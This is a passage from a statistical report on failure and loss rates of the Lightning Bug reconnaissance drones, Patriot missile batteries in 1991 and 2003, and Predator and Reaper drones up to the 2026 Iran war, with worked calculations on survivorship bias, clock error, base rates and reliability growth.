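so faults, navigation errors and unexplained disappearances took about 9% of flights. The periods don't match exactly, but the result is close to the 90% flight reliability that Ehrhard gives for 1972. By then the enemy was probably causing only about a fifth of the losses. Further protection against missiles would have done less for the return rate than better engines and navigation.

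Recovery was also a serious problem at first. Ehrhard says that in the early years of mid-air retrieval, it alone caused the loss of 40% of the drones. The success rate rose to 80% in 1969 and 98.1% in 1972–74. A force that recorded only combat losses would have missed one of its biggest early problems, which engineers could fix without knowing anything about the enemy.

However, the 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Whitmore counts 90 failures in 2,745 attempted catches over the whole war. At a 40% failure rate, crews would have reached 90 failures in their first 225 attempts. And if recovery alone had destroyed 40% of the drones, at most 60% could have returned, but the J model, which began flying in 1966, had a return rate of 65% even with losses to enemy fire. The 40% may cover only a short period, and it may also include missed catches after which the drone landed intact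 under its parachute.

The sources also disagree about losses to enemy fire. Ehrhard gives 200 combat losses, while sources that give the total of 578 usually say that more than half were shot down, which means at least 290. Both counts can't be right if they cover the same flights and define combat losses the same way. Over 3,435 flights, the combat loss rate is 5.8% by Ehrhard's count and at least 8.4% by the other.

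The loss rates by model offer a partial check on the two combat-loss totals. The models that entered service from late 1968 onwards made about 2,660 flights, so a combat loss rate of 2.5% would account for about 67 of their losses. For the total to reach 290, about four-fifths of the roughly 275 earlier losses would have to be combat losses, compared with about half for it to reach 200. The lower total fits better because crashes and failed recoveries were also common in the early years. But much of the gap could come from how each count classified drones that vanished.

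Decoys and bait also complicate the definition of a loss. The first nine decoys had no recovery equipment, and none came back. A decoy that drew fire away from a camera drone had served its purpose, so this report does not count it as a loss, just as it does not count a V-1 that exploded on London. Leaving out the nine lowers the overall loss rate only from 16.4% to 16.1%, but it would visibly change the rate for the spring of 1966, when the force was flying far fewer missions.

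In February 1966, in one of the most successful missions of the war, the Air Force sent a drone to be hit by an SA-2 missile. The drone's equipment recorded the missile's guidance and fuse signals and transmitted them to an aircraft at a safe distance until the missile destroyed the drone. Engineers used the data to build better jammers, and a senior Pentagon official called the flight the most significant contribution to electronic reconnaissance in twenty years.

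### Back without the pictures

A drone could return safely without having covered its targets. Ehrhard reports that the drones covered less than half of their planned targets up to the cease-fire of January 1973, mainly because of navigation errors. Whitmore gives average coverage of 40% for the early years. The failure rate by target was therefore above 50%, even while nearly nine in ten SC flights returned.

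The drones' navigation error makes missed targets unsurprising. Project CHECO puts the error at about 3% of the distance flown, meaning that half of all flights would be within that distance of the planned point. After 100 nautical miles, half would be within 3 nautical miles, but a drone at 500 feet had to pass within half a mile to a mile of its target to get a usable picture.

Because the camera photographed a continuous strip, only sideways error mattered. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a median error of 3 miles corresponds to a sideways standard deviation of 3/1.18 = 2.5 miles. The chance of passing within a mile of the target is then about 30%, and within half a mile about 16%. Corrections from the launch aircraft improved those odds, as did LORAN, a more accurate radio navigation system, from 1972. The move to low altitude had made an error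 of a few miles matter much more, because the camera covered a much wider area from 50,000 feet.

According to *Buffalo Hunter*, a page on the hobby site Psywarrior, the Air Force sent seven drones to photograph the Son Tay prison camp in September and October 1970, and none flew over it. If each drone had an independent 40% chance of success, all seven would miss about 3% of the time. But the missions had the same target and probably much of the same planning, so the same mistakes may have affected more than one of them.

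Whitmore also says that by 1972 the drones succeeded in providing good imagery 90% of the time. Ehrhard's 90% for the same year refers to flight reliability. Both can be true if most drones brought back clear pictures of something, though often not of the planned target. The chance of getting a particular photograph was much lower than 90%.

### Learning from the machines that came back

Maintenance crews could examine the drones that returned, but usually not the ones that were lost, so their damage records were subject to survivorship bias. If returning drones had many holes in the wings and few around the engine, that would not show that the wings most needed strengthening, because drones hit around the engine may not have returned.

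The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to correct for it in 1943, when he was advising the US military on damage to bombers. His simplest model assumes that aircraft are lost only through enemy hits and that each hit leaves the aircraft flying with the same probability q. Of all the aircraft that take i hits, a share q^i will return. So if A_i aircraft come back with i hits, the number that took i hits must have been A_i/q^i. Adding these up gives every aircraft that was hit, which is the total sent out, N, minus those that returned untouched, A_0:

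A_1/q + A_2/q² + A_3/q³ + … = N − A_0.

Everything in the equation except q can be counted at the home airfield. Suppose 100 aircraft set out. Forty-five return untouched, 24 with one hit and 16 with two, and 15 are missing. Then

24/q + 16/q² = 55,

which gives q = 0.8. Each hit had a 20% chance of destroying the aircraft, although nobody has inspected a single wreck.

The next step is to find the dangerous places. Suppose the engine makes up 20% of the exposed surface, and enemy fire lands evenly. It should then take 20% of all hits, but on the returning aircraft it has only 10% of them. The chance of surviving a hit to the engine is the overall q multiplied by the observed share and divided by the expected share:

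0.8 × 10/20 = 0.4.

A hit on the engine is fatal 60% of the time and, by the same calculation, a hit elsewhere is fatal 10% of the time. The armour should go around the engine, where the returning aircraft have fewer holes than expected.

Wald's first assumption would have caused errors with the Lightning Bug, because so many drones were lost without being hit. Suppose that 8 of the 15 missing aircraft in the example had engine faults and were never hit. The number of aircraft hit, which is the right-hand side of the equation, then falls from 55 to 47, and q rises to 0.89. The chance that a hit is fatal drops from 20% to 11%, so counting the breakdowns as combat losses would make enemy fire look almost twice as deadly as it was.

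The drones' film had the same bias, since it could show only attacks that had failed. One drone brought back a valuable picture, the first US photograph of the Soviet ATOLL missile, mounted on a fighter that was trying to shoot the drone down. The bait drone of February 1966 avoided the bias by transmitting its data before a missile hit it.

### Sent where crews would not go

Cloud covered most of the targets during the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972. Ehrhard counts 77 drone sorties at the height of the campaign and 12 by crewed RF-4C reconnaissance jets, and says the drones covered 93% of the targets that planners wanted photographed to assess bomb damage. Whitmore gives 93% as the drones' share of reconnaissance sorties, but the share from Ehrhard's counts is 87% (77 of 89). General John Vogt, then commander of the US air forces in Vietnam, said that an RF-4 sent alone into the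 heavily defended areas would come back shot up or not at all.

In 1972, drones flew about 12% of reconnaissance sorties. Crewed aircraft flew 3,853 sorties, many of them over less dangerous ground, so a simple comparison of loss rates would overstate the drones' vulnerability. Suppose drones and crewed jets both had a loss rate of 1% in lightly defended areas and 10% in heavily defended ones. If the jets flew 5% of their missions in heavily defended areas and the drones flew 80%, the jets would be lost on 1.5% of their flights and the drones on 8.2%. The drones' loss rate would be more than five times as high only because commanders sent them to heavily defended areas more often.

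Ehrhard thinks the drones probably saved some lives, but that commanders would mostly have gone without the pictures rather than send a crewed flight over Hanoi. The number of drones lost is therefore not an estimate of the number of pilots saved.

The improvement is harder to interpret because the missions also changed over time. High-altitude flights, on which losses stayed high, became rarer. The SD model's 2.7% loss rate comes from 1974–75, after the US had stopped bombing and suspended crewed flights over Vietnam, so the defences may also have been less active.

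Some early missions were deliberately dangerous. The first drone that China shot down, on 15 November 1964, was sent to provoke the air defences so that US analysts could study how they intercepted aircraft. An estimate of the risk of an ordinary photographic flight should exclude such missions, but the published totals for each model don't separate them.

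## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Engineers designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, but in the 1991 Gulf War it became the first system used in combat against ballistic missiles. Unlike a Lightning Bug drone, which was often lost when it failed, a Patriot battery usually survives its failures, which are letting a threat through or attacking friendly forces. To calculate its failure rate, investigators have to work out what happened in the sky, and they argued about that for years after 1991.

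### From radar echo to launch

Each battery has one radar, one control station and eight launchers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, explains how the battery identifies a ballistic missile. When the radar detects an object, the computer checks whether it has the characteristics of a target the crew want to intercept. The computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It sets a "range gate" around that point and ignores everything outside. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed target, and the battery can fire.

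The control station then steers the interceptor almost head-on towards the target. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reports that a small radar in the interceptor sets off its warhead, which in 1991 threw out 50-gram metal pellets and was lethal within 5 to 10 metres.

In automatic mode, the computer launches at anything it classifies as a threat unless the crew stop it. In semi-automatic mode, it proposes a target and waits for their approval. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the first supervised autonomous operation and the second semi-autonomous operation. An Army general told Congress in March 1991 that US crews had been using automatic launch, while the Israelis wanted to work manually. Hildreth (1992) includes his statement in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical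 Missile Effectiveness*, a study for the Congressional Research Service.

### From 96% to 9%

Iraq launched 81 modified Scud missiles during the war, by the Pentagon's count. Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them, some 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. Engaging a Scud means firing at least one Patriot at it, whatever the result.

Patriot's official success rate fell for a year and a half. Hildreth's collection covers the claims made in 1991. The later claims come from three sources: Davis's GAO testimony to Congress, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992); Sullivan and colleagues; and a written GAO review, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*, published in September 1992.

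| Date | Claimed success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 33 of 33 (General Schwarzkopf) | Scud "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42 (President Bush) | Scud "intercepted", not always destroyed |
| March 1991 | 45 of 47, or 96% (Army) | Scud "successfully intercepted" |
| February 1992 | 70% (Army project manager) | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the protected area |
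| April 1992 | 59% (Army) | Scud hit, though not necessarily destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% (same Army study) | Warhead destroyed, with high confidence |
| September 1992 | 9% (GAO) | Warhead destroyed or disabled, with strong evidence |

The 59% and 25% figures come from the same study, but the lower one counted only cases with a destroyed warhead and better evidence. Allies also defined success differently. The Army could count a diverted warhead as a success even if it exploded somewhere else, while Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

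The wartime claims relied heavily on the batteries' own displays, which showed a "probable kill" when a Patriot detonated near the point where the computer expected the target to be. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a kill, and the computer would still record one. Some operators reported destroying more warheads than there were Scuds. Better data were scarce because the Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared this would shut the system down.

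After the war, the Army treated the absence of ground damage as evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Davis found that one engineer had surveyed the damage in Saudi Arabia in 24 days, covering about a third of the engagements there. He always arrived days or weeks after the impact, often after someone had filled in the crater. Many of the warheads the Army listed as destroyed had come down in desert, sea or thinly populated areas. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds, so even an unexploded warhead was weak evidence of a hit.

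GAO's 9% is the share of Patriot engagements with strong evidence that a Scud was destroyed, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud. GAO reviewed the 11 or so kills in which the Army had high confidence and found such evidence for about four, out of 44 engagements. The other seven may also have been kills, but the data were insufficient to prove it. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) incorrectly presents the 9% as the share of engaged Scuds that Patriots destroyed. An exact 95% interval for 4 successes in 44 attempts runs from 2.5% to 22%, but it would be misleading here because it counts all 40 unproven engagements as failures.

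The success rate per interceptor was much lower, since four kills from 158 Patriots launched would be 2.5%. The modified Scuds tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that at least 45% of the Patriots went after debris or false targets. That leaves at most 87 aimed at real warheads, or two for each engagement, which matches the Army's usual practice of firing in pairs.

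### What the news footage could prove

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought television footage could settle some of the argument. Postol (1992) told Congress that his tapes covered about 30% of the engagements. He and his colleague George Lewis later assessed 27 to 29 of the 44 engagements, or about two-thirds.

Their method allowed for the poor quality of the pictures. A news camera recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second moved 2,000/30 = 67 metres between frames. The Patriot could have exploded at any moment between two frames, so the Scud's position at that moment was uncertain by up to 67 metres. Postol and Lewis called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap between Scud and explosion was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. The true gap was then at least

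(3 − 1) × 67 = 133 metres,

more than ten times the lethal distance. Filming at an angle made no difference to the result, because it shortened the gap and the Scud's movement in the same proportion.

The analysts scored 24 of 32 interception attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they judged the outcome from what emerged from the fireball, flashes on the ground and damage reports. They scored 28 engagements as failures and found no evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead.

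The Army and Raytheon, which built the Patriot, rejected the tapes as evidence. For GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), auditors interviewed experts who also thought the tapes inadequate. Test-range cameras record 120 to 250 frames a second, many more than ordinary video, a single camera cannot show depth, and broadcasters might have spliced together different engagements. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that ordinary video would nearly always show the Patriot exploding behind the Scud, even after a hit, and that a missile without a live warhead can produce a bright flash when it strikes the ground. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, thought Israel and Saudi Arabia would have suffered far more destruction if the Patriots had stopped almost no Scuds.

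Sullivan and colleagues, a panel convened by the American Physical Society, found most of the technical objections unconvincing. Slow cameras and the lack of depth information make it impossible to measure a near miss, but they do not mean that an apparent miss of more than 100 metres could have been a hit. GAO had reported the experts' opinions without doing its own technical review of the tapes.

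Zimmerman's point about ground flashes matters more. If all 28 failures are real, at most 16 of the 44 engagements (36%) succeeded, even if every unfilmed one is counted as a success. But about nine of the 28 were scored as failures mainly because of a flash on the ground. If those nine warheads were duds that Patriots had disabled, the maximum rises to 57%, close to the Army's 59%. The rate would be that high only if Patriots also succeeded in every case that Postol and Lewis did not score as a failure. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, said that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel, which would be 6% of about 16 engagements. The true rate was very probably well below 59%, but nobody collected the data needed to calculate it.

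### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base, did not fire. GAO traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a Scud's position, it had to convert the count into seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that each tenth came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so after h hours the clock error was

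36,000 × h × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 × h seconds.

At 2,000 metres per second, this shifted the range gate by about 7 metres for every hour of running time.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error | Shift of range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.028 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.069 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.165 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.343 s | 687 m |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after 8 hours, so the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar searched the wrong area, and the battery never tracked the Scud.

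The Army had received the Israeli data two weeks earlier, on 11 February, and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that no crew would run a battery that long. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports from Army documents that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. It reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

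A constant failure rate would describe this fault badly. If engineers had tested the battery in 300 separate runs of 10 hours each, the clock error would have caused no failures, and the rule of three would have put the failure rate below 1% per run. Thirty runs of 100 hours would have taken the same 3,000 hours and exposed the fault every time. A Scud arriving at a random moment in a 100-hour run would have had an 80% chance of finding the battery unable to track it, but there was almost no risk in the first 20 hours and failure was nearly certain afterwards. Hours since the last restart were therefore a better measure of exposure than total operating hours.

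Alpha Battery did not fire, so the deadliest Patriot failure of the war does not lower the success rate if only launches count as engagements. Postol and Lewis counted it as a failure.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot fire units. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that these units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. The Army had much weaker evidence for its interceptions in 1991.

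However, the targets were easier. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Iraq had fired slower missiles instead of Scuds and that the Patriots had failed to stop low-flying cruise missiles. The board's nine successes leave out the cruise missiles because the Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. Even for the ballistic missiles, nine successes in nine attempts are compatible with a miss rate of up to 28%, using the exact formula behind the rule of three.

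The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, a battery misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Another misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter before the fighter fired.

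The board said it often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The first was the electronic system for telling friend from foe, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The second was poor communication, which could leave a battery with little information from other radars and aircraft. The third was the Patriot's largely automatic operation. The software suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained crews to trust it. The board recommended giving operators more control.

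Other accounts give different causes. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience with the Patriot, who argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the shootdowns to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better organizational culture could not have prevented them. These explanations are partly compatible, since better software might have prevented the wrong classification and better training might have helped the crew question it. But more training would have helped little if the crew had no independent information about the aircraft.

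### Two shootdowns, two rates

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate of friendly shootdowns was

2/41,000 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 sorties.

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Per engagement, the rate was

2/11 = 18%.

Both rates are correct. The rate per sortie looks tiny because it counts every flight, including those no battery came close to attacking, while the rate per engagement looks large because it counts only the occasions when a battery fired. A pilot who wants to know how dangerous the Patriots are over a whole campaign needs the rate per sortie, and an officer deciding whether to trust the computer's next launch needs the rate per engagement.

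Neither is precise, as the exact intervals show.

| Exposure | Rate of friendly shootdowns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sorties | 4.9 per 100,000 | 0.6 to 17.6 per 100,000 |
| Engagements | 18% | 2.3% to 52% |

The upper limit for the rate per sortie is 30 times the lower, despite the 41,000 flights, because the ratio between the limits depends almost entirely on the number of events, which was small. If the third incident had ended in a Patriot shootdown, the rate would have been 50% higher. The batteries shared the same software and unreliable identification system, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

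The number of sorties measures exposure only roughly, because one flight could pass several batteries. If each of the 60 fire units had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and the error rate would have been less than one in a million. The board estimated that possible observations ran into the millions, so even a very low chance of error could produce a shootdown.

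### When nearly everything in the sky is friendly

In 2003 there were about 4,600 friendly sorties for every enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. With such a ratio, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognizes every enemy missile but mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on a fraction f of sorties. With M missiles and F friendly sorties, the share of alarms that are false is

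(f × F) / (f × F + M).

The table applies this to 41,000 friendly sorties, first with the 9 missiles of 2003 and then with an invented attack by 1,000.

| False-alarm rate per friendly sortie | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false, 9 missiles | Share of alarms that are false, 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 98% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 0.005% | 2 | 19% | 0.2% |

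With nine real missiles, a classifier that is right about 99.9% of friendly sorties would be wrong in 41 of its 50 alarms. The last row is close to what happened in 2003. For only 10% of alarms to be false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 41,000.

In a heavy missile attack, most of the same classifier's alarms would be real and a crew would have little time to check each one, so automatic launch makes more sense there than in a campaign with nine enemy missiles in 30 days. The false-alarm rate from one campaign might apply in another if the aircraft and identification system were similar, but the 18% per engagement would not, because it also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires.

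A second check can help if it fails for different reasons from the first. If the friend-or-foe system had independently caught 90% of the misclassified aircraft, the 41 false alarms in the second row would have fallen to about 4. The board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which can reduce the number of friendly aircraft a battery might mistake for a threat, even if the classifier does not improve.

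## Predator and Reaper: accidents, then losses over Yemen and Iran

The MQ-1 Predator and its larger, faster successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are remotely piloted US drones that can watch a target for hours and fire missiles at it. By September 2021 the two types had flown about 4.75 million hours for the US Air Force, mostly over countries where opponents had few weapons that could reach them. Reapers then met stronger air defences, first those of the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and from 28 February 2026 those of Iran. Because the Reaper has both a long accident record and a combat record, we can estimate how much an armed opponent adds to its ordinary loss rate. The main difficulty is that the Air Force has not published how many hours Reapers flew near Yemen or Iran.

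### A pilot on another continent

A pilot and a sensor operator fly each Reaper from a ground station, which can be in the United States while the aircraft is over the Middle East (Business Today, *Pentagon faces $1.3 billion blow*). Their commands travel by satellite and arrive a second or more late, so a separate crew near the runway has usually handled take-off and landing over a direct radio link.

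Between commands, the autopilot holds the course, height and speed the pilot has set, or follows a programmed route. If the link fails, the aircraft flies a route the crew loaded beforehand until the signal returns. People choose the targets and fire the weapons. The Reaper is therefore much less autonomous than the V-1 or the Lightning Bug in normal flight, but about as autonomous as the Lightning Bug after it loses its link.

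### What the accident tables leave out

The Air Force Safety Center's last public tables for the Reaper run through fiscal 2021. The table below adds exact Poisson intervals to their totals.

| | Reaper | Predator |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 2,673,310 | 2,079,054 |
| Class A mishaps | 62 | 134 |
| Class A rate per 100,000 hours (95% interval) | 2.3 (1.8–3.0) | 6.4 (5.4–7.6) |
| Aircraft destroyed | 43 | 117 |
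| Destroyed per 100,000 hours (95% interval) | 1.6 (1.2–2.2) | 5.6 (4.7–6.7) |

The intervals for the two types are far apart, so chance can't explain why the Predator crashed 3.5 times as often.

These rates exclude losses to enemy action, which the Department of Defense exempts from mishap reporting. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) also exempts the loss of a drone if a commander knowingly sent it into conditions where the mission outweighed the risk of losing it. The command only has to email a short account to the Air Force's safety chief. A Reaper lost to icing on a risky but important flight could be missing from the accident tables. The exemption covers only drones, so it makes their accident rates look better in comparisons with crewed aircraft.

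Some losses are hard to classify even with full information. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes a crew who flew a Reaper for nearly ten minutes without engine power before a forced landing. US forces then destroyed the aircraft. The engine failure looks like an accident, but the Air Force's rules exempt equipment that troops destroy to keep it from an enemy from being counted as an accident. The classification could depend on how badly the landing had damaged the Reaper.

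The Class A rate also depends on the cost threshold, which had already risen from $1 million to $2 million around 2010, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*. The number of aircraft destroyed is the better measure of change over time because the threshold doesn't affect it.

### Fitting a curve to the Predator's improvement

The Predator's average hides a large improvement. In the five years to fiscal 2005 its loss rate was 14.2 per 100,000 hours, compared with 5.6 over its whole career. Engineers often describe this kind of fall with a reliability-growth curve that J. T. Duane of General Electric proposed in the 1960s. Larry Crow, at the US Army's analysis agency AMSAA, later turned it into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA. It gives the expected number of losses after T flight hours as

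N(T) = K × T^β.

The loss rate is constant if β is 1 and falls as hours build up if β is below 1. The average rate up to T is N(T)/T, and the current rate, the slope of the curve at T, is β times that average. For a type with β = 0.5, the current loss rate is therefore half the lifetime average.

Two facts are enough for a rough fit. The Predator had 117 losses by 2,079,054 hours, and it began the five years to fiscal 2005 with about 17,000 hours. If it ended them with H hours, the curve must satisfy

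K × (H^β − 17,000^β) = 0.000142 × (H − 17,000).

The right-hand side is the number of losses in those five years. The table solves the equation for three assumed values of H.

| Assumed total hours by end of fiscal 2005 | β | Loss rate per 100,000 hours at end of career | Fall in rate with each doubling of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 23% |
| 150,000 | 0.56 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 200,000 | 0.49 | 2.8 | 30% |

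On any of these assumptions, the Predator's loss rate fell by roughly a quarter each time its total hours doubled. But a curve with two unknowns always fits two facts perfectly, so the calculation can't show that the curve has the right shape. Checking the shape would require yearly counts.

### Design, practice or longer flights

The curve also doesn't show why the rate fell, because design, training and use all changed as the hours accumulated. An analyst at the Air Force Safety Center credited better pilot training and changes to the airframe. Air Force Times (2018) reported that rates dropped sharply as operators got more practice, then levelled out.

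A Predator commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine thought the drone's reputation was unfair, because his small fleet flew about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 fighter wing in combat. Those extra hours explain the large number of crashes but not the high accident rate, which already accounts for hours flown. His better argument was that the Predator's accident rate was falling faster than the F-16's had when that fighter was entering service.

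Longer flights could also lower the hourly crash rate without making the aircraft safer. Suppose half of all crashes happen during take-off or landing, and the average flight becomes twice as long. Each hour of flying then includes half as many take-offs and landings, so the hourly crash rate falls by 25%. That is about the same drop as the fitted curve shows for a doubling of total hours. Separating the two effects would require the number of flights, but the published totals include only hours.

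The Reaper's record provides some evidence that design affects crash rates. The same air force flew both aircraft, yet even at the end of its career the Predator was probably crashing about twice as often as the Reaper did on average. The Safety Center's analyst pointed to the Reaper's redundant systems, which let a backup take over when a part fails. But the Reaper's lower rate is not due to design alone, because it entered service after years of experience with the Predator.

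The Reaper's loss rate shows little sign of continued improvement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* gives an average of nearly 4.6 Reapers destroyed a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021. If the fleet flew at its 2021 pace of about 283,000 hours a year throughout that period, that is 1.6 losses per 100,000 hours, the same as the lifetime rate. A growth curve through these figures would have a β close to 1.

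A low mishap rate in a single year may be due to chance. In fiscal 2017 the Reaper flew a record 292,000 hours with only four Class A mishaps, its lowest rate up to then. At its lifetime rate, it would have averaged 6.8 mishaps over that many hours, but chance alone would produce four or fewer in about one year in five.

Experience also does not remove every kind of fault, because a fleet with millions of flight hours still contains parts near the end of their lives. The propeller in the magazine's headline came off because of a worn ring, a part with a known history of wear. Maintenance crews were due to replace the ring after about 1,500 flight hours, but it may have worn out sooner.

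### After the tables stop

More recent accident data are incomplete. Air Force Times (2024) reported 10 Reaper mishaps in fiscal 2023, more than for any other aircraft type, but that number includes both Class A mishaps and the less serious Class B ones. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* found 12 Reapers lost to non-combat accidents in Air Force reports going back to 2021. Five years of flying at the 2021 pace would total about 1.4 million hours, which gives a loss rate of about 0.8 per 100,000 hours, half the earlier rate.

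The true rate is probably higher. The Air Force had 230 Reapers in September 2024 and 182 in October 2025, so it may have flown fewer hours than this estimate assumes. Accident reports can also take a long time to appear, and drones lost on flights known to be risky may not get one. The older rate of 1.6 is a more reliable baseline because it is based on more than 40 losses and a known number of flight hours.

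### Yemen

The Houthis shot down seven Reapers in the spring of 2025, by Task & Purpose's count. Estimates for longer periods conflict. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Houthis shot down 17 over nine years, while DeCamp (2026), in *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War*, reports more than 20 lost in Yemen in 2024 and 2025 alone. These counts can't both be right if they define a loss the same way, but the larger one may include crashes or Houthi claims that US officials never confirmed.

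The seven Reapers lost in the spring of 2025 allow a cautious estimate of the loss rate. At its 2021 pace, the whole Reaper fleet would have flown about 71,000 hours in those three months, which gives about 10 losses per 100,000 hours, six times the accident rate. Most of the fleet was not over Yemen, so the loss rate there was probably much higher. If a tenth of the hours were flown within range of Houthi missiles, the rate for those hours was about 100 losses per 100,000 hours.

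### From 16 to 45 over Iran

The campaign the US called Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026. The EurAsian Times (2026) dates its end to a ceasefire on 7 April, about 40 days later, but some strikes resumed within weeks.

Much of the public count comes from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a list for members of Congress first published on 12 May. The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026) reports that the list has notable omissions and that its compilers had only public information. The other figures come from press reports. Tiền Phong's *Iran tuyên bố phá hủy hàng chục MQ-9 Reaper* relays a count by Bloomberg, The Jerusalem Post cites an estimate by a US defence official, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*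 carries the Washington Post's reporting. ABNA's *Informe* repeats a claim by Tasnim, an Iranian news agency.

| Date in 2026 | Reapers | What the count covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | At least 16 | Downed over Iran | Task & Purpose |
| May | 24 | Lost or damaged, from public reports | Congressional Research Service |
| May | At least 24, perhaps 30 | Shot down, destroyed at bases or lost in accidents | Tiền Phong |
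| June | 28 | Lost, citing the congressional list | The Washington Times |
| July | Roughly 30 | Downed by Iran | The Jerusalem Post |
| 13 August | At least 45 | Lost during the war, from any cause | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 5 October | 45 | Lost or damaged | Congressional Research Service |
| Late November | About 58 | Shot down, by Iranian claim | ABNA |

Several of these numbers share a source. The 45 in the October list comes from the August press report, so it doesn't confirm that report. The Washington Times gives 28 Reapers in a total of 42 aircraft, but the other aircraft known by May add up to 18, which leaves only 24 Reapers. The newspaper probably combined a revised Reaper count with the earlier total.

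Iran's claim deserves more caution. Tasnim also says that Iran shot down 20 MQ-1C Gray Eagles, an Army drone related to the Predator, between 31 May and 21 November. At an even pace, Iran would have claimed about 15 by early October, but the congressional list had three. Undisclosed US losses could explain some of the difference, but a gap that large makes 58 a poor basis for a loss rate.

### Does the 45 include Yemen?

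Two counts of Reaper losses give the same figure for different scopes. In June the Washington Times reported at least 45 lost in the Middle East since 2017, adding 28 lost in the Iran war to 17 shot down by the Houthis. In August, three US officials told the Washington Post that at least 45 had been lost in the war with Iran alone. The August figure could be the June total, mistakenly attributed to the Iran war.

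The August figure of 45 very probably leaves out Reapers lost in the earlier fighting in Yemen. The Post describes the 45 as about a quarter of the 185 Reapers that the Air Force and Marine Corps had before the war, and that fleet no longer included drones lost over Yemen in earlier years. DeCamp counts the earlier Yemen losses separately, and the congressional list puts all 45 under operations against Iran since 28 February. The figure may still include some Reapers that the Houthis shot down during the Iran war, because the Post names Iran's allies in Yemen and Iraq among the threats the drones faced.

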